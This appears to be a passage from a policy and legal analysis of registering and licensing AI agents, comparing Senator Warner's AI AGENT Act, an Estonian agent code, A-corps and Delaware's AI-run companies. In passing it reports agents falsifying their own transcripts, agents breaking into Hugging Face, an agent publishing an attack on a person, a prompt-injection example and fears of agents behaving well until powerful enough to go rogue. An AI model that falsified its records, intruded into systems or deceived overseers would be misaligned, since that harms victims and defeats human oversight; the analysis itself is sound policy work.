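The bill is mostly about competition. Its full name is the Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act. It would give people the right to send an agent of their choice to any online platform with more than 50 million American customers or subscribers. A shopper could use an independent agent on Amazon instead of Amazon's assistant, Alexa. If she chose Alexa, it would have to serve her interests rather than Amazon's.

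The register supports this right by showing platforms which agents they have to admit. Warner's office, in *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), calls it a registry for trusted AI agents. But under the June text, Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), it is the providers who register, and one registration could cover any number of agents. (The details below come from that text. Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the introduced bill describes the same main parts.)

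### How a provider would register

Under the draft U.S. bill, a firm that sells a shopping agent, for example, would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, before the agent could use the interface that a large platform sets up for agents. The FTC could let firms register by declaring that they meet the rules (self-attestation). The FTC or a private certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft seems to let the agent start work before that evaluation is complete.

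The draft does not list what a registration must contain and leaves the form to the FTC. An injured person would need at least a legal name and an address for court papers.

Once the firm has registered, the platform must admit its agent on "fair, reasonable, and nondiscriminatory terms". The platform may still refuse an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud or whose user has withdrawn consent. It may also refuse one that fails its security standards, but then it must report the refusal to the FTC and tell the firm why. The June draft gives the firm 14 days to fix the problem. The firm can appeal, and the FTC can overrule a refusal that it finds arbitrary or unsupported by the information the platform submitted.

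In return, the agent owes its user several duties that no contract can remove:

- It must protect the user's data and may not use it for advertising or sell it.
- It may not benefit itself at the user's expense, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations.
- It must take the care that an ordinarily prudent person would take in the same position.
- It must record its actions as they happen and show the user those records on request.
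- It may not pass the user's authority to another company's agent without the user's express permission.

The law traditionally places these duties on people who manage someone else's affairs. In practice they fall on the provider, which must take reasonable measures to make its agents comply. The FTC can fine a provider for violations, counting each affected user as a separate violation, and it can withdraw the provider's registration. Deregistration could hurt more than a fine, because a provider whose shopping agent was shut out of the largest shops would have little left to sell.

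Because the FTC can withdraw it, this registration is partly a licence, though it would be much easier to obtain than an explosives permit.

A firm can also ask a recognised certification body to assess it. Certification creates a rebuttable presumption that the firm complies with its duties, so anyone who says otherwise has to prove it. The presumption in Warner's bill helps the registered firm, unlike the Massachusetts presumption about cars, which helps the injured pedestrian.

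Much would therefore depend on the certification bodies. The draft bars any body that a single provider or platform owns or controls, or that gets most of its revenue from one of them. A certification body could still get all its revenue from the firms it assesses, as long as no single firm supplied most of it. TRUSTe skipped checks even though it had many customers.

### When the agent exceeds its instructions

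Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. The hotel wants its money, and the user says she never agreed to the price. The bill does not address when an agent's booking legally binds its user or how to divide the loss among the user, the hotel, the platform and the provider.

Congress could reasonably leave this to ordinary contract law, since human assistants also book the wrong hotel. But contract law is mostly state law, so courts in New York and Texas may reach different answers about the same agent. Prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads, could make the case harder still. For example, a seller might hide text on its page that leads the agent to book the most expensive room.

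Warner knows about the gap and also wrote to the Treasury Secretary to ask how existing laws allocate liability when agents in finance cause mistakes, fraud or other losses, according to Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents*. The June draft would also set up a working group of federal agencies to propose ways to prevent harm to businesses and the government from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake". Because the group would only make proposals, it would not help the hotel with this month's charge.

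An agent can also avoid the register altogether by controlling the user's browser and appearing to be the user. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the bill is written as if agents access a platform through a separate entry point, and does not address this case. A provider that disliked the FTC's rules could ask its customers for their passwords, and NIST already complains that people hand them over.

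### Goodman's objection

Rutgers law professor Ellen Goodman raised a more basic problem in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (2026), about a week before Warner introduced the bill. She argues that releasing the bill as a discussion draft was a tacit admission that nobody yet has the technology to govern agents as it specifies. The draft requires reliable records, a way for users to cut off an agent immediately, and privacy and security controls that Goodman considers beyond the state of the art.

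Records are the hardest of these. A useful record would show why an agent acted as well as what it did, because only the reasons would reveal that it was secretly serving the platform. Goodman says a model's written reasoning is not yet a reliable guide to those reasons. When several agents interact, investigators may not be able to trace a bad result to any one of them. METR found that OpenAI's agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which supports this worry.

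Her objection is more persuasive against the agents' duties than against the register. The FTC could keep a list of companies using 1970s technology, but to punish an agent for disloyalty, it would need to know why the agent recommended one hotel over another. A hotel looking for someone to sue needs to know only whose agent made the booking, and a signed request can already show which company ran the agent.

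Goodman thinks the registration requirement could work despite the missing technology, since a law can push engineers to develop it if a capable agency enforces the law. She is less sure that the FTC is the right agency. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the President's power to fire the heads of independent agencies, and she thinks the requirement may depend on the FTC being more independent than it now is. Because removing a firm from the register can shut it out of the country's biggest platforms, a president who controlled the agency could use that power against a company he disliked.

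### The two registers compared

The table shows how the October draft of the Estonian plan and Warner's June text address the six questions applied to cars, guns and explosives.

| | Estonian agent code | AI AGENT Act |
|---|---|---|
| What carries the mark? | An agent acting under its user's extra code | The agent, once NIST has identified or written standards for showing its registration |
| Whom does the record name? | An individual user | The provider, or the user if they run their own agent |
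| How does anyone check the name? | Probably through the user's existing state identity | Perhaps only by self-attestation at first, with an evaluation within 180 days |
| Who may look it up? | Authorities | Platforms need to confirm registration; the draft gives the public no right to search |
| What follows from being named? | A link to the user, with no sign of a new liability rule | Duties to the user, FTC fines and possible deregistration |
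| What happens to people who never register? | Apparently nothing | Platforms may refuse their agents |

Estonia does better on the third question because the state has already checked who Tamm is, while the FTC would start with whatever the Ohio firm wrote on the form. Warner's bill does better on the last question because a provider that wants its agent to shop on the largest platforms has a commercial reason to register, whereas an Estonian has to decide that the code is worth the trouble.

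### Which victims each register would help

Warner's bill would help most the people who use agents. If Ms Novak's agent bought a £900 ticket on a covered platform after she set a £150 limit, she could demand its records and complain to the FTC. But she would hardly need the register to find the provider, because she chose it herself.

The Estonian code would mainly help organisations that already deal with the user. A bank that received an odd payment order could see that an agent sent it, that the agent worked for its customer, Tamm, and perhaps that he had allowed it only to view his balance. The bank could then stop the payment or call him.

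Strangers would get less from either system. The café owner with forty false reviews has no relationship with the agent that wrote them, its user or its provider. If the agent had posted them through a large platform's official interface, the platform would know the provider, which probably has a customer account for the user. Warner's register would identify only the provider, although CyberScoop describes it as a way to establish human ownership of agents. Knowing the provider would spare the café owner from writing to every AI company in turn, but they would still have to sue an unnamed defendant and ask a court to order the provider to disclose its customer.

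The rest of the June draft gives her little help. Its procedures let only users, large platforms and agent providers file complaints with the FTC. The agent's records go to the user, the person least likely to share them with her. The draft also exempts records that the user has told the agent to delete. This protects the privacy of somebody shopping for a pregnancy test, but it also lets a dishonest reviewer destroy the evidence. A record-keeping rule meant to help outsiders would have to put at least some records beyond the user's control.

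In Estonia, the reviewer would simply not give the agent a code. Even if the agent had one, the café owner could not look it up and would have to persuade an authority to do so.

Warner's draft counts a user who runs an agent for their own purposes as a provider. The operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an attack on Scott Shambaugh, would therefore have had to register personally before sending it through a covered platform's interface. But the agent used an ordinary GitHub account and posted the attack on its own blog, and the draft requires registration for neither. The operator could have stayed anonymous without breaking the registration rule.

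The same definition would cover many harmless people. A retired teacher who runs a free program on her own computer to tidy her account on a large social network would have to register with a federal agency. She might not mind if the form were as quick as the one for drones. But if it took longer, she would probably give the program her password instead, and the register would omit one of the few agents run from home that it might have covered.

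Hugging Face could not have identified its attacker from either register. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the break-in shows why FTC registration and authentication standards are relevant, but OpenAI's agents were not acting for any user and got in by exploiting security flaws. If OpenAI had registered as a provider of shopping agents, its entry would have been one of many, with nothing to connect it to the intruders. Estonia's October draft would not have covered the agents because they belonged to a company.

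## A compulsory register or licence for high-capability agents

Neither the Estonian code nor Senator Warner's bill does much for someone harmed by an agent whose operator stayed off the register. Ms Haddad, for example, sells rare ferns online from a nursery in Oregon. On the first Saturday of her spring sale, AI agents put her whole stock into shopping baskets to find out what delivery would cost. Each agent disappears after about four minutes, and another replaces it. The agents buy nothing, but the shop looks sold out all weekend and she loses about $8,000 in sales. The agents belong to Larkfield, a plant broker she has never heard of.

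Legal scholars have proposed several designs that would make Larkfield easier to find.

### A public register with an address for court papers

Hadfield's public register would give Ms Haddad an address for court papers. If the nursery's records showed Larkfield's registration, she could sue without knowing which employee had started the agents.

Other businesses would do much of the enforcement. Employers already face penalties if they hire people without checking their right to work, as do banks that open accounts for unregistered companies. Hadfield would put a similar duty on businesses that deal with agents. Larkfield's suppliers and delivery firms would each have to check its registration. Revoking the registration would work as an off-switch because nobody could lawfully do business with the agent.

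Revoking an agent's registration would stop it from trading but not from running. An agent that posts insults or guesses passwords doesn't need anyone to do business with it, so losing its registration would barely affect it.

Hadfield argues that only a public register can help strangers such as Ms Haddad. The proposal does not specify what a single registration would cover. It calls for durable identification, but if an agent runs for only four minutes, the only lasting thing to identify is the firm that runs it.

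### The A-corp

Arbel and colleagues propose registering a company instead of an agent. Their "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, could own property, sign contracts and be sued. Humans would own it and AIs would run it. The owners would have to identify themselves when forming the company, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land.

Each A-corp would sign its requests with a secret key, and a national registry would hold the matching public key. A shop would check each signature against the registry. The AI in charge could issue narrower permissions to other agents, much as Ms Novak limited what her agent could spend on a flight. The registry could also publish limits, such as a $10,000 cap on what an agent may commit Larkfield to.

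Any act signed with the key would count as Larkfield's own. An ordinary company can sometimes argue that an employee acted outside the job, but Larkfield could not argue this about an agent, because the law would not recognise the agent as separate from the company. Larkfield would be responsible for every copy of the agent, however many there were, because they would all sign for Larkfield.

That rule seems too harsh if someone steals the key. A Massachusetts car owner can escape liability by showing that someone took the car. An A-corp that guarded its key carefully and reported the theft promptly should have a similar defence.

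The company's owners would normally risk only what they had invested. Courts could reach their other assets if they had given the company too little money, mixed its money with their own or used the company for fraud. An owner who ordered the harm would have no such protection.

Arbel and colleagues expect many businesses to ask for A-corp credentials voluntarily, because they will want somebody to sue if a deal goes wrong. But a pedestrian hit by a driverless car never chose to deal with it, and a money launderer's business partners would rather not know who they are dealing with. The scholars would therefore eventually require agents that act in public to do so through A-corps, and businesses to check their credentials. A business that failed to check might share liability for any harm the agent caused. A lighter version would cover only high-risk fields such as finance, health care and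 critical infrastructure.

The A-corp is also meant to deter agents directly when their owners could not have prevented the harm. Arbel and colleagues compare such an agent to a Walmart employee who commits murder. Punishing only Walmart would ignore the person best placed to prevent the crime. Since an agent needs money and computing power for almost any goal, a court could influence it by taking its A-corp's assets. They predict that the AIs in charge of an A-corp would then give broad powers only to agents that shared their goals, and that badly run A-corps would go bankrupt.

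No A-corp exists, so this prediction is untested. Some critics will say that it attributes human fears and wishes to software. The scholars reply that an agent only has to act in ways that tend to achieve a goal, whether or not it feels anything. That seems right, but the agent must also plan far enough ahead to avoid a lawsuit, which is more plausible for an agent that manages a company than for one that runs for four minutes.

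A more serious worry is that an agent might behave well only until it was powerful enough to stop doing so, and that an A-corp would let it gain that power legally. Arbel and colleagues answer that such agents would seek resources anyway, that courts can see and seize what an A-corp owns, and that agents which profit from lawful trade have more to lose by going rogue. But seizure would come too late if the agent needed to succeed only once.

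Others fear that AI-run companies would come to own much of the economy. The scholars reply that the profits of automation will go to somebody in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This assumes that governments would still be willing and able to do so.

Tracing Larkfield requires only the registry, the key and the named owners, whether or not these predictions are right. Legislators may be tempted to leave those requirements out. On 29 May 2026 Argentina's government sent its Congress a bill to allow companies run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to include "Automatizada" in its name and pay for harm its agents cause. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by the same three scholars, calls this "a label, not a leash", because a victim would still have to work out which company's agents were responsible.

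The historian Yuval Noah Harari objects that giving AI the legal status of a company would let it into the systems that run finance, the economy and politics. The scholars answer that agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration, disclosed owners and revocable credentials would make them easier to control. Their answer works only if a legislature passes all of those safeguards, and Argentina's bill has none of them.

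### Legal protection as a reward for registering

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, relies on incentives instead of compulsion. The proposal has three levels:

- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier.
- Standard registration records defined attributes of the agent and brings legal protections.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a third party's promise to pay valid claims, and a contract for resolving disputes that both people and software can read.

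The main protection is limited liability, which courts could remove in cases of abuse. Werbach expects the register to give insurers the information they need to cover agents, so that the system could sustain itself without government mandates. The register would run on a blockchain, a database that many computers maintain jointly. Arbel and colleagues think a blockchain would be a drawback, because its designers wanted to avoid government involvement and keep users anonymous, whereas an A-corp is meant to show the state who is responsible.

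A reward would probably work on Larkfield, which has assets to protect and can expect to be sued one day. It offers little to people who expect never to be found, because anonymity already protects their assets.

### Delaware's AI-run company

Delaware, where nearly 2.3 million businesses are registered, has drafted a law that would make AI-run companies easy to sue while letting the people behind them stay hidden. According to Spotlight Delaware, a committee studying business uses of AI proposed a testing ground where agents would run whole companies.

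John Nay, chief executive of the AI company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, argue in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026) that without such an entity, AI-run business will move offshore, to anonymous infrastructure that no court can reach. Stan (2026) points out in *Delaware AIC* that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the programme and Nay founded the firm building it. In October, House Oversight Committee chairman James Comer asked Delaware's governor for documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn (2026) reports in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* that nobody had introduced the bill by 19 November.

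The Delaware General Assembly's draft *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would create the artificial intelligence company, or AIC. Each AIC would have a single owner, called its member. During the test, the member must itself be a Delaware company or similar entity, not a human. The AIC's public certificate lists its member, its purpose, its registered agent (a firm that accepts court papers) and the fact that an AI runs it. Whoever signs the certificate must add their name and the capacity in which they are signing, and it may contain nothing else.

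If a Mr Voss owned Blue Heron LLC, and Blue Heron owned Larkfield AIC, the certificate would name only Blue Heron, and a lawyer could sign it. Delaware does not make ordinary LLCs publish their owners, so Voss might appear in no public record. The registered agent would have contact details for a human representative, who need not be Voss. The state would hold Larkfield's application, including any criminal convictions of its key staff, but the public could not see it. Officials could share the application with other agencies or a grand jury, but private claimants are not among the permitted recipients.

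Ms Haddad could still sue Larkfield. The registered agent must have a staffed office, accept her papers and forward them to both the company and its representative. The draft would also help her prove her case, because it presumes that an AI agent intended the foreseeable results of its acts and requires the AI manager to record each action it takes. This gives her most of what Hadfield wants for claimants, but it doesn't put a human owner on record, as Arbel and colleagues want.

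Her main difficulty would be finding out that an AIC was involved. Before dealing with a counterparty, an AIC must disclose its member's name and contact details and its registration number, and explain how to complain. But the draft defines a counterparty as an organisation that enters into a transaction with the AIC, which excludes individuals. Larkfield's agents bought nothing from the nursery, so they probably owed it no disclosure.

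Even if she won, payment would depend on how much money Larkfield had. An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash, which the Secretary of State will set. If Larkfield had enough capital when the harm occurred, Blue Heron would not have to pay just because it owned Larkfield. It would still be liable if it had used Larkfield for fraud or wilful lawbreaking, or had knowingly let it do business outside its stated purpose. If Larkfield had too little capital, its creditors could make Blue Heron pay in the missing money.

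The simplest improvement would be to require the certificate to name the humans who ultimately control the member. This would be very little work for an honest applicant.

### Which agents should need a licence

Admission to Delaware's programme is a form of licensing, because a committee can refuse an applicant. No committee could judge every shopping agent in the country, so a legislature would have to decide which agents are dangerous enough to need a licence.

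Basing the requirement on the capability of the underlying model is attractive because only a few companies train the strongest models. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register for models beyond GPT-4, then the largest available. Developers would tell the government in confidence how they had trained a model, what tests they had run and what risks they knew about. They would not have to meet any standard, so this was registration and not licensing. The threshold was set at GPT-4 because the government knew little about models beyond it, not because they were known to be dangerous, and the proposers expected it to change. Anyone can now download models stronger than GPT-4.

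Existing and proposed rules for the most advanced models also focus on developers. New York has opened registration for large developers under its RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes two federal proposals. The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which amounts to a licence. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties.

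These rules cover companies like OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, but Larkfield only rents a model. Ms Haddad might try to claim from the model's developer under the draft SAFE AI Act. She would have to find out which model the agents used, and the developer might reply that the agents had done exactly what Larkfield asked.

Model capability is also only a rough guide to harm. In the fictional 2030 story, small, cheap agents did the probing, and default passwords were enough to get in.

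A licence could instead depend on what an operator allows its agents to do. A regulator could list the actions that require a licence, such as moving other people's money, prescribing medicine or controlling a power station. An operator should know in advance whether its agents will do them. Because agents do not always follow their instructions, the rule should cover any listed action that an agent's tools and passwords let it take, even if its operator has told it not to.

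The value at stake is easiest to measure for payments. A limit of a few hundred dollars would exempt a teenager whose agent buys concert tickets. But an operator could get around it by splitting a $50,000 purchase into 500 payments of $100, so the limit would have to apply to the total over a week or month. A dollar limit would not work for a false accusation or a stolen password, which have no obvious price.

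The most sensible scheme would probably require a licence for a short list of dangerous actions, with an exemption for small payments, and simple registration for everyone else who runs agents commercially. Larkfield would have to register but would not need a licence. Capability thresholds would still be useful for developers, who know most about what their models can do.

### The chances of finding Larkfield

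A rough calculation can show how much compulsory registration might help Ms Haddad. The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured them. Each is the chance that one link in the identification chain holds if the earlier links have held.

| Link | Honest firm | Operator avoiding identification |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carries a valid registration | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The nursery's records capture it | 0.8 | 0.8 |
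| The register entry is accurate | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The law makes the named party answerable | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four links hold | 0.62 | 0.14 |

For an honest firm, the chance that all four links hold is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or about 0.62. Ms Haddad therefore has no answerable defendant in almost four cases out of ten, even though no single link fails more than one time in five. For an operator who avoids registration, the chance that the first link holds falls to 0.2, and the overall chance falls to about 0.14.

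Even 0.14 is probably too high, because someone who wants to stay hidden but registers anyway may well use another person's name. If only half of those entries were accurate, the figure would be about 0.07.

Suppose that the nursery's shop software refuses any agent without a valid registration. More of the honest firms would register their agents, and the software would record each registration when the agent entered. If this raised each of the first two links to 0.98, the chance of finding an honest firm would rise from 0.62 to 0.82.

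If operators were dishonest, the check would prevent more harm than it would help trace. Of 100 attempts to fill the nursery's baskets, 20 would come from registered agents and 80 from unregistered ones. If the software turned away half of the unregistered agents and the rest got in by posing as human customers, 60 attempts would succeed instead of 100. Ms Haddad would find an answerable operator in about 17 of those 60 cases, compared with 14 out of 100 before. Her chance of finding the operator after a harmful visit would double to 28 percent, mostly because there would be fewer harmful visits.

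### Copies, open-weight models and foreign operators

A register still works when an agent is copied, provided every copy carries its operator's mark. Copies that nobody controls are harder to deal with. Blycha and colleagues cite Anthropic research from October 2026 suggesting that AI models may be able to replicate themselves without access to a data centre. For such copies, a register could name only the person who started the first one. One reasonable rule would keep that person liable until they reported losing control, which would give them a reason to warn the authorities early.

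An open-weight model running on someone's own computer is like a home-made gun because there is no provider to insist on registration. Arbel and colleagues mention a freely available version of an OpenAI model from which users have removed most of the safeguards. They reply that agents need computing power, and that sellers would prefer to deal with an A-corp because courts would enforce the contract. That might stop someone who needs to rent a thousand chips from running an unregistered agent, but not someone who already owns a few. A law could still require that person to register, and if it applied to all operators, it would probably avoid the self-incrimination problem in *Haynes*.

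Hadfield would require foreign developers to register before selling in the country, and this could work for agents too. A broker in Singapore that wanted American customers would register because those customers would have to check its registration. Arbel and colleagues hope that countries will recognise one another's A-corps if they meet minimum standards. This would help victims only if an American registry refused an Argentine automated company that had not disclosed its owners.

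These measures would not deter a foreign gang that only wants to steal. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are right that strict rules could push some activity offshore, but that is a better reason to make registration cheap and quick than to protect owners from their companies' debts.

### Companies without assets

Ms Haddad might use the register to find a real company at the right address, but that company might have only $300 in the bank. Her chance of finding an answerable firm is 0.62. If defendants could pay in seven cases out of ten, her chance of getting paid would be 0.43.

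Hadfield says agents with legal personhood would have to hold assets or insurance. Delaware's draft sets a minimum amount of capital, and Werbach requires a bond at the highest level of registration. Arbel and colleagues rely more on courts to make owners pay if they have put too little money into the company. Insurance or a bond seems better for victims, who would otherwise have to win a second argument about how the owners had run the company.

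If registering brings limited liability, victims of large losses may even be worse off than with no register. Suppose that without a register a victim has a 10 percent chance of finding the operator, who can pay in full. With one, she has a 62 percent chance of finding a company that can pay no more than $50,000. (These numbers are also illustrative, and they ignore cases where a court makes the owners pay.)

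On average, Ms Haddad would recover about $5,000 of her $8,000 with the register, compared with $800 without it. Someone who had lost $1 million would recover an average of $31,000 with the register and $100,000 without it. Victims who had lost more than $310,000 would be worse off, on average, with the register.

A legislature could avoid this by basing the size of the bond on the harm an operator's agents could do. It could also withhold limited liability for harm to strangers. A supplier can protect itself by asking a thinly funded company to pay in advance, but Ms Haddad had no chance to do that.

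### Small users and anonymity

A compulsory scheme would put duties on Ms Haddad as well as Larkfield. If her shop let in an unregistered agent, she might share liability for any harm it did to others there. A nursery with two employees cannot write its own verification software, so the company that supplies its online shop would have to build in the check. It would make sense to put the legal duty on that company too.

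Large businesses may also struggle to comply. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations now have AI agents that nobody approved and that the directors often don't know about. A firm would have to find those agents before it could attach its registration to them.

The burden would be hardest to justify for individuals. Someone whose agent rebooks a dental appointment should not have to form a company, put capital into it and file public documents. A provider could instead cover its customers' agents under its own registration and keep a private record of the customers' names.

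That would also preserve some anonymity. A tenant might want an agent to send newspapers evidence about a dangerous landlord without revealing who she is. Arbel and colleagues reply that people acting for themselves would face no new identity checks. They also suggest that an agent's credential could work like a payment card, which a shop can check is valid while the bank withholds the holder's name unless legal process requires disclosure.

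The card model is hard to reconcile with the proposal to record A-corp owners publicly. Public names seem right for firms that run agents as a business, and the card model or a pseudonymous identifier for individuals. The tenant would still have to trust her provider not to leak her name.

If shops queried the registry each time an agent entered, the registry would build a record of where each agent had been, much as plate cameras do for cars. It could avoid this by publishing a list of revoked registrations for shops to download, just as browsers already download lists of revoked website certificates.

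### Registering a fleet

Larkfield's agents run for four minutes each, so registering them individually would produce thousands of entries in a weekend, nearly all for agents that no longer existed. Registering the whole fleet once would be simpler. Every Larkfield agent would present the same fleet number. The entry would give the company's legal name, an address for court papers and the name of a person with the power to stop the agents, similar to a responsible person at a quarry.

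Larkfield would keep its own log of which employee or customer started each agent, with a copy that the agents could not change. Ms Haddad would need only the fleet number to sue, and a court could order Larkfield to produce the log.

The named individual should not have to pay for the lost fern sales. They would have to answer calls, stop the agents in an emergency and keep the register entry accurate, and would face a personal fine for neglecting these duties. If they were automatically liable for all harm, competent people would refuse the job and firms might give it to a junior employee with no money or authority. Delaware's draft gives an AIC five days to tell its registered agent about a change in its representative's details, which also seems a reasonable deadline for updating a public register.

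Revoking a fleet number would stop all of Larkfield's agents, including those that answer customers' questions. A regulator might hesitate to do that over a few baskets of ferns, so it would also need narrower powers, such as barring the fleet from reserving goods it does not intend to buy.

A fleet number is less informative if it belongs to a provider with a million customers. The provider could then have a duty like that of a British car keeper, who must name the driver when the police ask. If the provider could not name the customer because it had never checked who they were, it would have to compensate the victim itself.
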